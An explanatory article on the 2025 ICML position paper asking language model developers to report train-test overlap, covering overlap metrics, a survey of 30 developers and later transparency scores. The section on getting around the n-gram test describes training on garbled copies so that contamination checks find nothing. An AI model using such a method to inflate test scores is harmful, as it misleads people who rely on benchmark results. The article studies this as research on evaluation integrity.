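# The ICML 2025 Position Paper "Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap"

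## What the paper proposes and how it came about

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* is a position paper that Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and five colleagues at Stanford University presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. It argues that developers who publish a language model's scores on a public test set should also show how much of that test set was in the model's training data. (Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Developers can release the training data, so that anyone can check, or publish overlap statistics for the test sets they reported. Nine of the 30 models the researchers examined met this standard.

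The paper asks developers to report overlap only when they publish scores on public tests, and only for the tests they chose to report. Zhang and colleagues let each developer decide how to measure overlap and where to publish the figure, which could be in a transparency report or a model card (a short document describing a model). They propose a professional norm, with no regulator or penalty to enforce it. They compare it to the practice in statistics of attaching a confidence interval to an estimate to show how uncertain it is. Both an interval and an overlap figure help readers judge how much to trust a result. The comparison is imperfect because statisticians largely agree on how to compute an interval, whereas developers measure overlap in several incompatible ways, and Zhang and colleagues decline to say which is best.

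### Why a test should be new to the model

A test set is a collection of questions with reference answers. Researchers run a model on it to estimate how well the model will answer other questions of the same kind, including those from users. The estimate depends on the test being new to the model. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it recalled an answer or worked it out.

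The paper's main example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported results for it on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and, according to Zhang and colleagues, claimed that there was no contamination. A Twitter user then showed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This drop is difficult to explain without memorised solutions, although ten problems is a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder.

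Machine learning once had a simple safeguard against train-test overlap, because whoever designed an evaluation generally specified both a training set and a test set. Other researchers trained on the first and reported results on the second. SQuAD, a 2016 collection of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, came with held-out examples for this purpose. A careless designer could still leave duplicates in the two sets, but at least one party could see both.

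With web-scale training, developers now assemble their own training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests and often put them online. An outside researcher therefore has the test and the score but not the training data needed to interpret them. Zhang and colleagues address their demand to developers because only developers can compare the training data with the test. Even developers may have incomplete knowledge of their training data. Web data comes with poor records of its origin, and they suspect that companies do not always keep good track internally of what went into each stage of training.

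The authors are test builders themselves. Several of them work on HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many companies' models. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and Percy Liang have worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. The authors cite the index as a precedent, hoping that more reporting of overlap will lead to better and more uniform methods of measuring it.

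### What overlap is and how it arises

Zhang and colleagues define train-test overlap as the extent to which "the evaluation test data appears in the training data". Overlap is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on both the model and the test set, so a model can overlap heavily with one test set and not at all with another. A developer who reports scores on 14 public tests would need to report an overlap figure for each one.

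The definition is hard to apply. "The training data" covers several stages, from pretraining on a vast body of general text to later fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets and safety training, and a test question could enter at any of them. "Appears" is also hard to pin down. Most developers look for n-grams (runs of consecutive words or pieces of words) that the test shares with the training data, so they miss translated or paraphrased questions. The paper acknowledges that string matches are not its ultimate concern. Its concern is how well a model generalises to material unlike what it trained on, and it suggests that the idea of overlap could extend to whole tasks or domains. For instance, a model might have trained on thousands of problems of the same type as the test's, but on none of the test's own. That model has no overlap under the narrow definition, but a reader trying to interpret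 its score would still want to know about those problems.

The paper describes three ways test material gets into training data. The simplest is scraping, or collecting text from the web in bulk. Test designers often post their questions and answers on public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets. A developer who scrapes the web may pick up those files.

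Many tests also draw on text that was public before the test existed. SQuAD's held-out questions are about Wikipedia articles, which any developer can easily include in a training set. Deleting the SQuAD files from the training data would not remove this overlap, because the passages are also on Wikipedia. But a model trained on a passage may not have been trained on the question or the answer, so it is less obvious that its score is too high.

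The last way test questions can end up in training data is through testing itself. To evaluate a model like GPT-4, a researcher sends it the questions through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI may store the questions and train a later model on them. This could happen even if the test's designers never posted it anywhere, because they have to show the model the questions to get a score.

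Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how much each route contributes, and say only that understanding the causes better may help people find remedies. None of the three routes requires an intention to cheat. A developer acting in good faith can have high overlap and not know it until someone compares the training and test data.

### Why "overlap" and not "contamination"

Train-test overlap is more commonly called contamination. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid that word because it implies damage, and they think overlap is not necessarily bad. For example, the CivilComments test set comes from news sites. When part of it appears in a model's training data, this is probably because both contain the same news articles, not because the test answers leaked.

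A match can also be useful information in itself. One example in the paper is a stock phrase from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam: "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". Finding this phrase in the training data does not prove that any particular test question was there, but it suggests that the model trained on LSAT questions or similar text, which a reader of its LSAT score would want to know.

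The neutral word "overlap" may also have a tactical advantage, although the authors do not mention one. A company might be more willing to publish an overlap figure than a contamination figure, which would seem like a confession. However, the neutral word fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument, whose urgency comes from harmful overlap. To explain why silence does harm, the authors turn to cases like Codeforces, in which the overlap (if that is what it was) made a model look better than it was.

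### From preprint to position paper

"Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap" first appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October 2024. Its authors had given developers until 1 September to supply further information, and considered only models with results published before then. Submissions opened in January 2025 for that year's ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, which has a separate track for position papers.

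ICML's position paper track began with the 2024 conference. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (2023), the track's chair, Kiri Wagstaff, invited papers that would stimulate "productive, civil" discussion. The 2025 call set out the required form in some detail. The title had to begin with "Position:" and state the view; one of the organisers' invented examples was "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning". Authors had to identify the work as a position paper in the abstract and put the position in bold in the introduction. They also had to include a section called "Alternative Views" that described and answered at least one viable opposing position. The 2024 review criteria did not include this last requirement. Two days before the deadline for full papers, the organisers updated the call to make clear that the section could not go in an appendix.

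Reviewers in the position paper track were asked to judge mainly whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure in the field, "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees with the position". Reviewers in the main track look for original research and novel results. The organisers still expected position papers to offer evidence and sound reasoning, and they directed papers to the main track if they reported new research without advocating a position.

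By that standard the paper did well. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), lists 73 papers in the track: 12 talks, 12 spotlight posters and 49 ordinary posters. Zhang and colleagues' paper was a spotlight poster, which puts it in the top third of the accepted papers. Given the brief, this suggests that the reviewers thought the question deserved the field's attention, though a reviewer could have supported the paper while opposing the norm.

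The paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. In July 2025 the ICML text replaced the arXiv preprint, without "Position:" in the title. The original preprint and the ICML text have the same thesis and the same survey, which has a cut-off of September 2024. Most of the changes are in the argument around the survey.

The first version had a section on existing strategies for dealing with overlap, such as keeping tests private or writing new ones. The revision renamed it "Alternative Views" and changed little else in it. The section fits that heading only loosely, because ICML had asked for positions opposed to the paper's own, and Zhang and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to these strategies. The section includes no argument that developers should keep overlap figures to themselves, or that the figures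 are not worth producing. Under ICML's somewhat stricter 2026 call for position papers, a position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and reviewers also look for plausible steps towards putting it into practice.

The revision also argues, in a new section, that not reporting overlap leads to unsupported claims and to accusations of cheating that nobody can settle. Some of the section's examples are more recent than the preprint. In one, critics alleged cheating when OpenAI's o3 model was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. In another, Anthropic claimed in 2025 that its models had reached a "zero to one" moment in Capture The Flag, a type of hacking exercise. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken exercises by producing memorised answers. The ICML version therefore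 uses some events from 2025 to argue for reporting, while its information on what developers report dates from 2024.

The authors also added a section on standardisation, which the preprint had mentioned mainly as a hope for the future. They moved the company-by-company account of what developers disclosed from the body of the paper to an appendix, apparently to make room within ICML's eight-page limit.

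Three further appendices are new and address the worry that companies will not share their training data with outsiders. They describe a protocol in which outsiders publish the test questions and the code for comparing them with training data. The developer runs that code privately and produces a result for each question. The outsiders then combine these results into a figure for the whole test set and publish it, without seeing the training data. The developer's step takes the most computation, because training sets often run to several terabytes. Combining the results takes little, so the outsiders can try different ways of doing it without asking the developer to run the comparison again.

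The authors had evidently tried the protocol with real companies. Almost all the providers they dealt with were willing to share results for individual questions as long as these did not identify the questions or the matching text. One provider shared the matching text. Another ran only an earlier version of the protocol, which recorded a yes or no for each question, and the authors could not get the newer version to run there. These appendices read like part of a larger project that was later cut down, because the authors promise combined figures "in the results section", but that section of the published paper has only the survey's scores.

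## How train-test overlap is measured

The protocol needs developers' code to compute a definite measure of overlap. Zhang and colleagues chose n-gram matching because most developers already used some form of it and it takes relatively little compute. It is a white-box method, which means it searches the training data itself. Black-box methods infer overlap from a model's outputs and are less reliable.

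### Matching n-grams

The program first splits each test item into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lists every run of n consecutive tokens, called an n-gram. An item of k tokens contains k − n + 1 n-grams, so a 12-token sentence contains ten 3-grams. The program stores the n-grams from all the test items in a lookup table, reads through the training data, and marks every n-gram that is also in the table. The table holds the test n-grams because they fit in memory, whereas terabytes of training data do not.

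This produces a list of shared n-grams for each test item. Zhang and colleagues looked at how the developers of seven earlier models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, turned such lists into numbers, and found three measures. In the formulas below, G(x) is the set of n-grams in a test item x, and G(D) is the set in the training data D.

Binary overlap is 1 if the item shares at least one n-gram with the training data, and 0 if it shares none:

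binary(x) = min( |G(x) ∩ G(D)|, 1 )

Jaccard overlap is the fraction of the item's n-grams that are in the training data:

Jaccard(x) = |G(x) ∩ G(D)| / |G(x)|

(The name is a little loose. The standard Jaccard index divides by everything in either set, which here would include the whole training set and make every result close to zero.)

Token overlap is the fraction of the item's tokens that lie inside at least one shared n-gram:

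token(x) = (tokens of x inside a shared n-gram) / (all tokens of x)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the measures with the 12-word sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". Suppose each word is a token, n = 3, and three of the ten 3-grams are in the training data: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". Binary overlap is then 1, and Jaccard overlap is 3/10. Token overlap counts each word once. The first two 3-grams share two words, so the three cover seven words, and token overlap is 7/12, or about 0.58.

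The paper also sets a threshold, adapted from Meta's work on Llama 2, that classes an item as "dirty" if its token overlap is at least 0.8 and "clean" otherwise. The example sentence overlaps on the binary measure but is clean under the threshold. All the measures pool matches from the whole training set, so a token overlap of 7/12 does not mean that any one document contained seven of the words. The threshold seems closer to common sense here, because the three matches could come from three unrelated documents.

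For real measurements, Zhang and colleagues use n = 13, the most common choice in their survey. Two texts are unlikely to share 13 tokens in a row by accident. But an item with fewer than 13 tokens contains no 13-gram, so the program would miss it even if the training data included it word for word. The program can also miss longer items. If someone changes the thirteenth word of a 25-word question, no 13-gram will match the original, because every run of 13 words includes that word.

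A smaller n detects more overlap. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens and reports that, on almost every test set, the longer ones missed items that seemed to have raised the models' scores. But short n-grams also match a lot of unrelated text. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used 8-grams for its Llama 3 models, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they flagged so many items that Meta could not estimate the effect on the score well.

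### From single items to a test set

A test item usually has an input, such as a question, and a reference, such as the correct answer or the list of options. The protocol's code scores the two separately. Zhang and colleagues planned to run the code on the tests in HELM.

"Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap" proposes two totals for each test set. "Possible overlap" covers items that share at least one 13-gram with the training data, with separate counts for inputs and references. "Likely overlap" covers items whose input and reference are both "dirty", meaning each has a token overlap of at least 0.8. A long reading passage that shares one sentence with a news site in the training data would count as possible overlap but not likely overlap.

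The stricter total, likely overlap, misses overlap in the many tests that have short answers, because a reference with fewer than 13 tokens can never match. Most answers in SQuAD are only a few words long, so a model could train on the complete SQuAD file, questions and answers included, and most of the items would still not count as likely overlap. To see this overlap, a reader would have to look at possible overlap, which also includes every accidental match. Even when both parts of an item match, they may not have appeared together, since the code looks for each of them anywhere in the training data.

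### What developers actually did

Writer, a company that sells AI models to businesses, ran the paper's script on its training data. The other developers who reported overlap used their own methods.

OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the text, drew three 50-character strings at random from each test item and searched GPT-4's pretraining data for them. It marked an item as contaminated if any of its strings matched, then recalculated the score without the marked items.

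For Llama 3.1, Meta marked a test item if a large enough share of its tokens lay inside 8-grams from the pretraining data. For each test, Meta picked the threshold that gave the biggest statistically significant difference between the model's score on the whole test set and its score on the clean part. This difference is called the estimated performance gain.

Before training its Qwen2 models, Alibaba removed a training sequence if it and a test item had a "common subsequence" of at least 13 tokens that made up at least 60% of the shorter text. A common subsequence consists of tokens that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with other tokens in between, so this rule can catch a test question even if someone has added a few words to it. Later, Alibaba removed every test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data and checked whether the score fell.

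Apple used prefiltering, which means removing matching text before training. It dropped documents that shared an n-gram of 4 to 13 tokens with a test item, unless the n-gram passed a "common-usage" threshold of 1,000. It did this for 12 of the 24 test sets on which it reported results.

The table shows the result each rule would give for a training document that contains the 12-word example sentence verbatim, again with one token per word.

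| Model | What has to match | Would it catch the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One of three random 50-character strings | Yes (the sentence has 55 letters) |
| Llama 3.1 | Enough tokens inside shared 8-grams | Yes |
| Qwen2 | A common subsequence of 13 or more tokens, or a 13-gram | No |
| Apple Intelligence | An n-gram of 4 to 13 tokens that is not too common | Yes, unless its phrases are common |

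If the methods give different results for an exact copy, comparing one company's percentage with another's is of little use. OpenAI's figure also depends partly on chance, because it checks only three random 50-character strings from each question. If half of a question's possible strings were in the training data, the check would miss them all about one time in eight. Meta's figure depends on how well its models did, because Meta used their scores to choose the threshold. Apple's prefiltering gives what Zhang and colleagues call an "implicit 0", which means only that nothing was left that Apple's own rule would catch.

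OpenAI and Meta have also changed their methods between models, which makes each company's results hard to compare over time. OpenAI matched tokens for GPT-3 and characters for GPT-4. Meta looked for runs of more than 10 tokens for Llama 2 and then switched to 8-grams.

An overlap figure can be informative even when it isn't comparable with others. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google. Meta marked 52% of it as contaminated but found virtually no effect on the score. A reader who saw only the percentage would probably have dismissed the score.

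### What a match can mean

Zhang and colleagues ran their code on The Pile, a large open training set from the research group EleutherAI, and looked at what kind of text was matching. Some matches were apparent leaks of test questions. One was a long arithmetic expression from MATH, a set of competition problems, and another was a statement about normal subgroups from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. (The second could also have come from an algebra textbook.)

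Many of the other matches had little to do with the test itself. They included quotations from news stories, novels and song lyrics, as well as stock phrases, such as the standard opening of a programming problem ("The first line of the input contains a single integer n") and the alphabet written out as a list. Others were names long enough to fill an n-gram, such as "AF-S DX Nikkor 18-55mm f/3.5-5.6G VR Lens".

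Binary overlap gives both the lens and the leaked question a score of 1. Apple's exception for common phrases is one way to deal with this. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by filtering or weighting n-grams by how often they occur, but decided that it made too little difference to justify the complexity. They suggest that future measures report different types of overlap separately. That seems right, but someone would have to sort the matches, and the protocol is designed so that outsiders don't need to see them.

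### Rewritten questions

Matching misses paraphrases and translations. On this point, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Yang and colleagues showed that substantial overlap can remain after OpenAI's filtering.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a model with open training data. They converted a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. For each test item, they selected 100 close matches from each of five datasets. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test problem. If so, the pair counted as "semantic duplicates".

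They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then tried published filtering methods on the duplicates. The best was GPT-4's 50-character method, which removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5, which includes 20-gram matching, removed less than 1% of either set. All the methods together removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

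N-gram matching looks very poor by these numbers, but that judgment depends on what counts as overlap. Only 10% of the Codeforces pairs were paraphrases in the same language, and fewer than 2% were translations. In 63% of the pairs, the problems were different and shared only an algorithm. One MBPP exercise is to write a function for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function in another programming language that does the same thing, so a model that learned from the duplicate has arguably just learned some programming.

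The headline percentages are also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since wrongly accepting one of 500 candidates is enough for an item to count as having a duplicate. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. The researchers had a stronger model review the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. They consider their figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates.

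Their training experiment is harder to dismiss. They took 250 murder mysteries from a reasoning test called MuSR and wrote four new versions of each of the first 125 with the same underlying logic. They mixed these 500 texts into a set of 10,000 training examples, so that each mystery had about as many duplicates as they estimated for a typical MBPP item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the comparison model getting worse, and after five passes there was no gain.

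If this result holds more widely, it undermines the usual way of estimating how much overlap affects scores. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all compared scores on the full test set with scores on its clean part. But the 125 mysteries that improved had no duplicates of their own and would have been in the clean part. Training on half of a test can raise the score on both halves, and the difference between them then understates the effect. The result may not hold for every test, however. Rewritten versions of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, gave almost no benefit.

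Spiesberger and colleagues also reviewed the filtering methods that developers had disclosed up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Nearly all of them match strings, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Only Google, in its report on Gemini 2.5, mentions a check based on meaning, and it does not explain how the check works.

### Getting around the n-gram test

Percy Liang, who co-wrote the position paper, also worked on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether a model can learn a text without seeing any of its n-grams. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained the model again.

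When researchers deleted only exact copies of certain passages from the training data, the newly trained models could still finish up to 40% of those passages. When they deleted everything that shared even a 5-gram with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. They looked for the sources of a few passages the models could still finish and found near-copies of every one in the training data. Under the strictest filter, the passages the models could still finish were mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% figure is not the failure rate of a normal overlap check, because it came from a filter that requires 50 identical tokens, which is much weaker than a search for 13-grams.

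They also tried to defeat the test. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and produced up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. In some copies they replaced many of the tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. The copies shared no n-grams of the chosen length with the original. After training on the copies, many of the models could reproduce the original text, and larger models generally did better. For one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded when about half of the tokens were random.

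A dishonest developer could therefore train on a test and truthfully report no n-gram overlap. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should report other measures as well. This is good advice, mainly because near-copies of test questions get into training data by accident. A developer who wanted to cheat would have little need for this trick, since it could publish a false number.

### Which training data to search

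A developer also has to decide which stages of training to search. OpenAI and Meta compared their tests with pretraining data. The company Writer also searched its instruction-tuning data (examples of requests and good responses), and Alibaba searched both pretraining and post-training data. Zhang and colleagues say that being precise about the training set is important but beyond the scope of their paper.

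Searching only Olmo 3's pretraining data would not have revealed its overlap with the ZebraLogic benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles in the data for the model's last training stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. The developers had applied a standard filter to the training data and reported a ZebraLogic score for the model. They have since corrected the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase.

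## Which developers disclosed overlap, and how they responded

Outsiders found the ZebraLogic copies because Olmo 3's developers publish its training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 developers to see how many published either their training data or their own measurements of overlap.

### How the survey worked

The authors started with the models on HELM's MMLU leaderboard and added others they considered important. For each developer, they chose the latest flagship model with published scores on public tests. They left out developers with no such scores, such as the Chinese company Baidu, because the proposed norm would not require them to report anything.

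Zhang and colleagues counted only results released before 1 September 2024, so some of the models they assessed were not the newest. They used Qwen2 rather than Qwen2.5 for Alibaba, and GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o for OpenAI. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4o (a document on a model and its safety tests) before the deadline, but they used GPT-4 because there was no paper on GPT-4o. OpenAI's score is therefore based on its GPT-4 report, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4o would have earned the same score.

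For each model, the researchers gathered papers, technical reports and company web pages, and listed every public test for which these reported a score. They then read the documents and searched them for "contamination", "overlap" and "gram", which also matches "n-gram". The search might have missed a developer that described its check in other words, but the developer could point this out later.

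Each developer received a score of 1 or 0. A developer earned a 1 by making its training data public or by reporting overlap on the public tests for which it had published scores. The report had to be detailed enough to be meaningful and had to describe the method clearly. Prefiltering counted as an implicit report of zero overlap.

The researchers then wrote to every developer that had scored 0. Each developer could dispute the score, point to something the researchers had missed, or provide new information for publication.

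### The scores

Nine developers received a score of 1. Four had open training data: EleutherAI with Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) with OLMo, Together AI with RedPajama-INCITE, and BigCode, a project of Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, with StarCoder 2. Another four had published an analysis of train-test overlap: OpenAI for GPT-4, Meta for Llama 3.1, Alibaba for Qwen2, and Writer for Palmyra X V3. Apple received a 1 because it had prefiltered the training data for Apple Intelligence.

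The other 21 scored 0. The paper found no analysis for 20 of them, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Microsoft's Phi 3, and models from DeepSeek and Mistral. The exception was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0 because Google gave too little detail about its method.

The published paper contains two minor errors that do not change the result. The introduction says that "the remaining 23 models" do not adequately report overlap, which implies 32 models in total, but the table of scores lists 21. The text also names GPT-NeoX where the table lists Pythia, another EleutherAI model.

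The abstract is more likely to mislead, because it says that overlap is reported for nine models and that the authors obtained new information about "three additional models", which sounds like a total of 12. A later passage makes clear that those three are among the nine, so only six of the 30 developers met the standard before the authors wrote to anyone.

### What a score of 1 leaves out

The scoring criteria require an overlap figure for each test set, but this requirement was not applied strictly. On a literal reading, three of the five developers with private data should have failed. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on eight public test sets but analysed overlap for only six. Alibaba reported Qwen2's results on 14 and analysed eight. Apple reported results on 24 and had filtered its training data against only half of them.

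Zhang and colleagues describe their threshold as a minimum, which is a reasonable starting point for a practice that hardly any developers follow. But developers decide which tests to leave out, and those may be the ones readers most want to know about. Apple filtered against GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not against MATH or the programming test HumanEval. Alibaba's analysis omitted TheoremQA and LiveCodeBench, among others.

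The scores also don't reflect the quality of the methods, which the paper calls "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive", so a weak search gets the same 1 as a thorough one. Nor do they depend on the amount of overlap. A developer that reports a lot of overlap gets a 1, while one that has none but doesn't report this gets a 0. Open training data gets a 1 even if nobody has searched it. The paper doesn't include the companies' percentages and refers readers to the technical reports for them.

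The survey measures whether a reader could learn something useful about train-test overlap, which is a narrower question than whether a model's scores are sound. That is the right measure for an argument about disclosure, but using the table to rank models by trustworthiness would be a mistake.

### What developers did when asked

Writer did the most in response to the authors' request. It ran their script for 27 test sets and found some overlap on 13. It published its scores on HELM Lite, which includes nine public test sets, and reported overlap results for all nine as well as for others. Of the five developers with private data, Writer is the only one for which the paper documents complete coverage.

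The 13 test sets include CivilComments and two sets of news articles for summarising, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, as well as MATH, HumanEval and APPS (a set of programming problems). The count does not distinguish leaked questions from shared news articles and stock phrases.

Alibaba added a section on overlap to its Qwen2 technical report, where anyone who looks up the scores will also find the analysis. Apple had the least to do, since it had already said that it filtered its training data. After the authors' request, it named the 12 test sets it had filtered against, which was enough to raise its score from 0 to 1.

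These replies suggest that some developers had said nothing because nobody had asked. This can't explain every case, since the authors gave the same opportunity to the 21 developers that still score 0. The paper does not record what those developers replied, or whether they replied at all.

### The attempt at a common method

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to compute overlap in the same way, using shared test sets, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and the Canadian AI company Cohere were interested, but most developers did not adopt the approach. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives to be transparent.

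Not every interested company published results. Writer published results from the shared script, Meta published an analysis using its own method, and Cohere's Command R is among the models with no analysis. This is the paper's most direct evidence of what companies will do voluntarily, and it is fairly discouraging. The script was free and public, and the protocol let companies keep their training data private, but running the script still took computing time and could produce an embarrassing result.

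The authors described the nine developers as "promising adoption". They hoped that incentives to report overlap would grow as more people discussed it, and they planned to standardise methods once reporting had become normal. A second count was available for comparison by the end of 2025.

### The 2025 Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the third edition of the index, and 55 of its 100 questions are new. One new question is whether the developer measures and discloses train-test overlap, and the index cites the position paper on the need for this information. None of the 13 companies scored disclosed it adequately, including IBM, whose total of 95 was the highest in the index's history.

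The index includes the paper's proposed norm in its scoring, but this is not an independent endorsement, because Klyman, Bommasani and Liang co-wrote both.

Seven companies submitted their own reports for the index, and Wan and colleagues used public documents to prepare reports on the other six. Two team members scored each answer separately, and the companies could then respond. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the completed reports. Four of the 13 companies had passed the 2024 survey with earlier models.

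| Company | Earlier model | Overlap information in 2024 | Newer model | Overlap information in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Analysis for 6 of 8 test sets | o3 | None |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Analysis for 15 test sets | Llama 4 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 | Analysis for 8 of 14 test sets | Qwen 3 | Not adequate |
| Writer | Palmyra X V3 | Script run on 27 test sets | Palmyra X5 | Method but no figures |

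A stricter rule could explain part of the difference. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a company earns the point only if it describes its general method and gives an overlap figure for every capability test on which it reports results. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4 and Alibaba's analysis of Qwen2 would both have failed this rule. The rule also doesn't mention prefiltering, which had been enough for Apple.

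But the stricter rule does not explain OpenAI's zero, because o3 would have failed the 2024 survey too. OpenAI filled in its own report and answered only "Not disclosed" on overlap. In the same report, it cited o3's score of 71% on a software engineering test and its average accuracy of 0.888 on MMLU across 13 languages. The position paper objects to publishing scores without overlap figures.

Meta gave the same answer for Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. This also weakens comparisons between Meta's own models. Meta reported MATH scores of 61.2 for Llama 4 Maverick and 53.5 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. It had published an overlap analysis for Llama 3.1 on that test, so readers can partly account for overlap in the older score but not in the newer one.

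Meta had a particular reason to publish an overlap figure, because when Llama 4 came out there were rumours that Meta had trained it on test sets. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, called the claims "simply not true". His denial may well have been accurate, but it included nothing that outsiders could check.

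Writer said it had evaluated overlap for Palmyra X5 by n-gram matching and linked to the Stanford code, but it gave no results. The scorers noted in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* that Writer disclosed the method but not the amount of overlap. Writer had listed eight tests of the model's capabilities, so it needed to add only eight percentages, which would have taken little extra work if it had run the code. It updated its answers to several other questions but left this one unchanged.

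Alibaba's zero is harder to interpret. The company did not submit a report, so the index team compiled one. Alibaba's coverage of Qwen2 would also have failed the new rule, so the zero for Qwen 3 does not by itself show that Alibaba now discloses less. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* lists ZebraLogic among the tests for Qwen 3. Outsiders searched Olmo 3's training data for ZebraLogic puzzles, but they cannot do the same with Qwen 3's.

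OpenAI and Meta did not disclose overlap, and they also became less transparent more broadly. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-last in 2025. The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall is because Wan and colleagues deliberately made several questions harder, but they also found companies withholding information they had previously disclosed.

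"No company" also leaves out some developers, because the index excludes non-profit and academic developers, including AI2, the maker of OLMo. None of the four developers that passed the survey with open training data was among the 13. Apple and Cohere declined to take part. The index therefore shows what some large commercial developers disclosed, and its count of zero out of 13 should not be compared directly with the survey's nine out of 30.

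### Later models under the paper's criteria

Under the survey's more lenient criteria, results for models from 2025 are less uniform. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, describes the training data as public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. This would not count as open training data, because a description of categories doesn't let anyone search the data for test questions. GPT-5.2 could meet the criteria only through published overlap figures or prefiltering.

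Google's meaning-based check for Gemini 2.5 would probably not earn a score of 1 by itself, because Google did not explain the check and Gemini 1.5 Pro had failed to earn a 1 for a similar lack of detail.

Anthropic seems to have moved closer to the standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 because the survey found no overlap analysis, but Anthropic later described its filtering procedure for Claude Opus 4.5. Apple received a 1 for prefiltering after it named the tests involved, so Anthropic could earn one the same way. That 1 would not be very informative, because the procedure removed few semantic duplicates when Spiesberger and colleagues tried it. If more developers describe their filters without measuring the overlap that remains, the survey's standard will become easier to meet, but readers will learn little more about the models' test scores.

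Olmo 3 meets the paper's reporting standard because its training data is open. A description of its developers' filter alone would have implied zero overlap and hidden the ZebraLogic copies in the training data.

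## Does the argument for reporting hold?

The argument for reporting depends on four claims: a test score is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap, outsiders cannot measure the overlap well, developers can report it without undue burden, and reporting it would give people better grounds for trusting the scores.

### The Codeforces and Capture The Flag cases

The paper's main example of a misleading score is weaker than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues write that OpenAI reported state-of-the-art performance for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and claimed no contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does report 0% overlap for Codeforces, but it also gives GPT-4 a rating of 392, which is below the fifth percentile of human competitors. OpenAI ran the model on ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. The model solved no problems in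 roughly half of the simulated contests.

These numbers are consistent with the tweet that Zhang and colleagues cite against them, in which Horace He reported that GPT-4 succeeded on old problems and failed on recent ones. OpenAI's score came from recent contests, where GPT-4 did badly. A high score on old problems would have misled people, but OpenAI did not publish one. GPT-4 is therefore an odd leading example, especially as it is one of the nine models that passed the survey. Overlap statistics could not have exposed the problem, because OpenAI had already published them.

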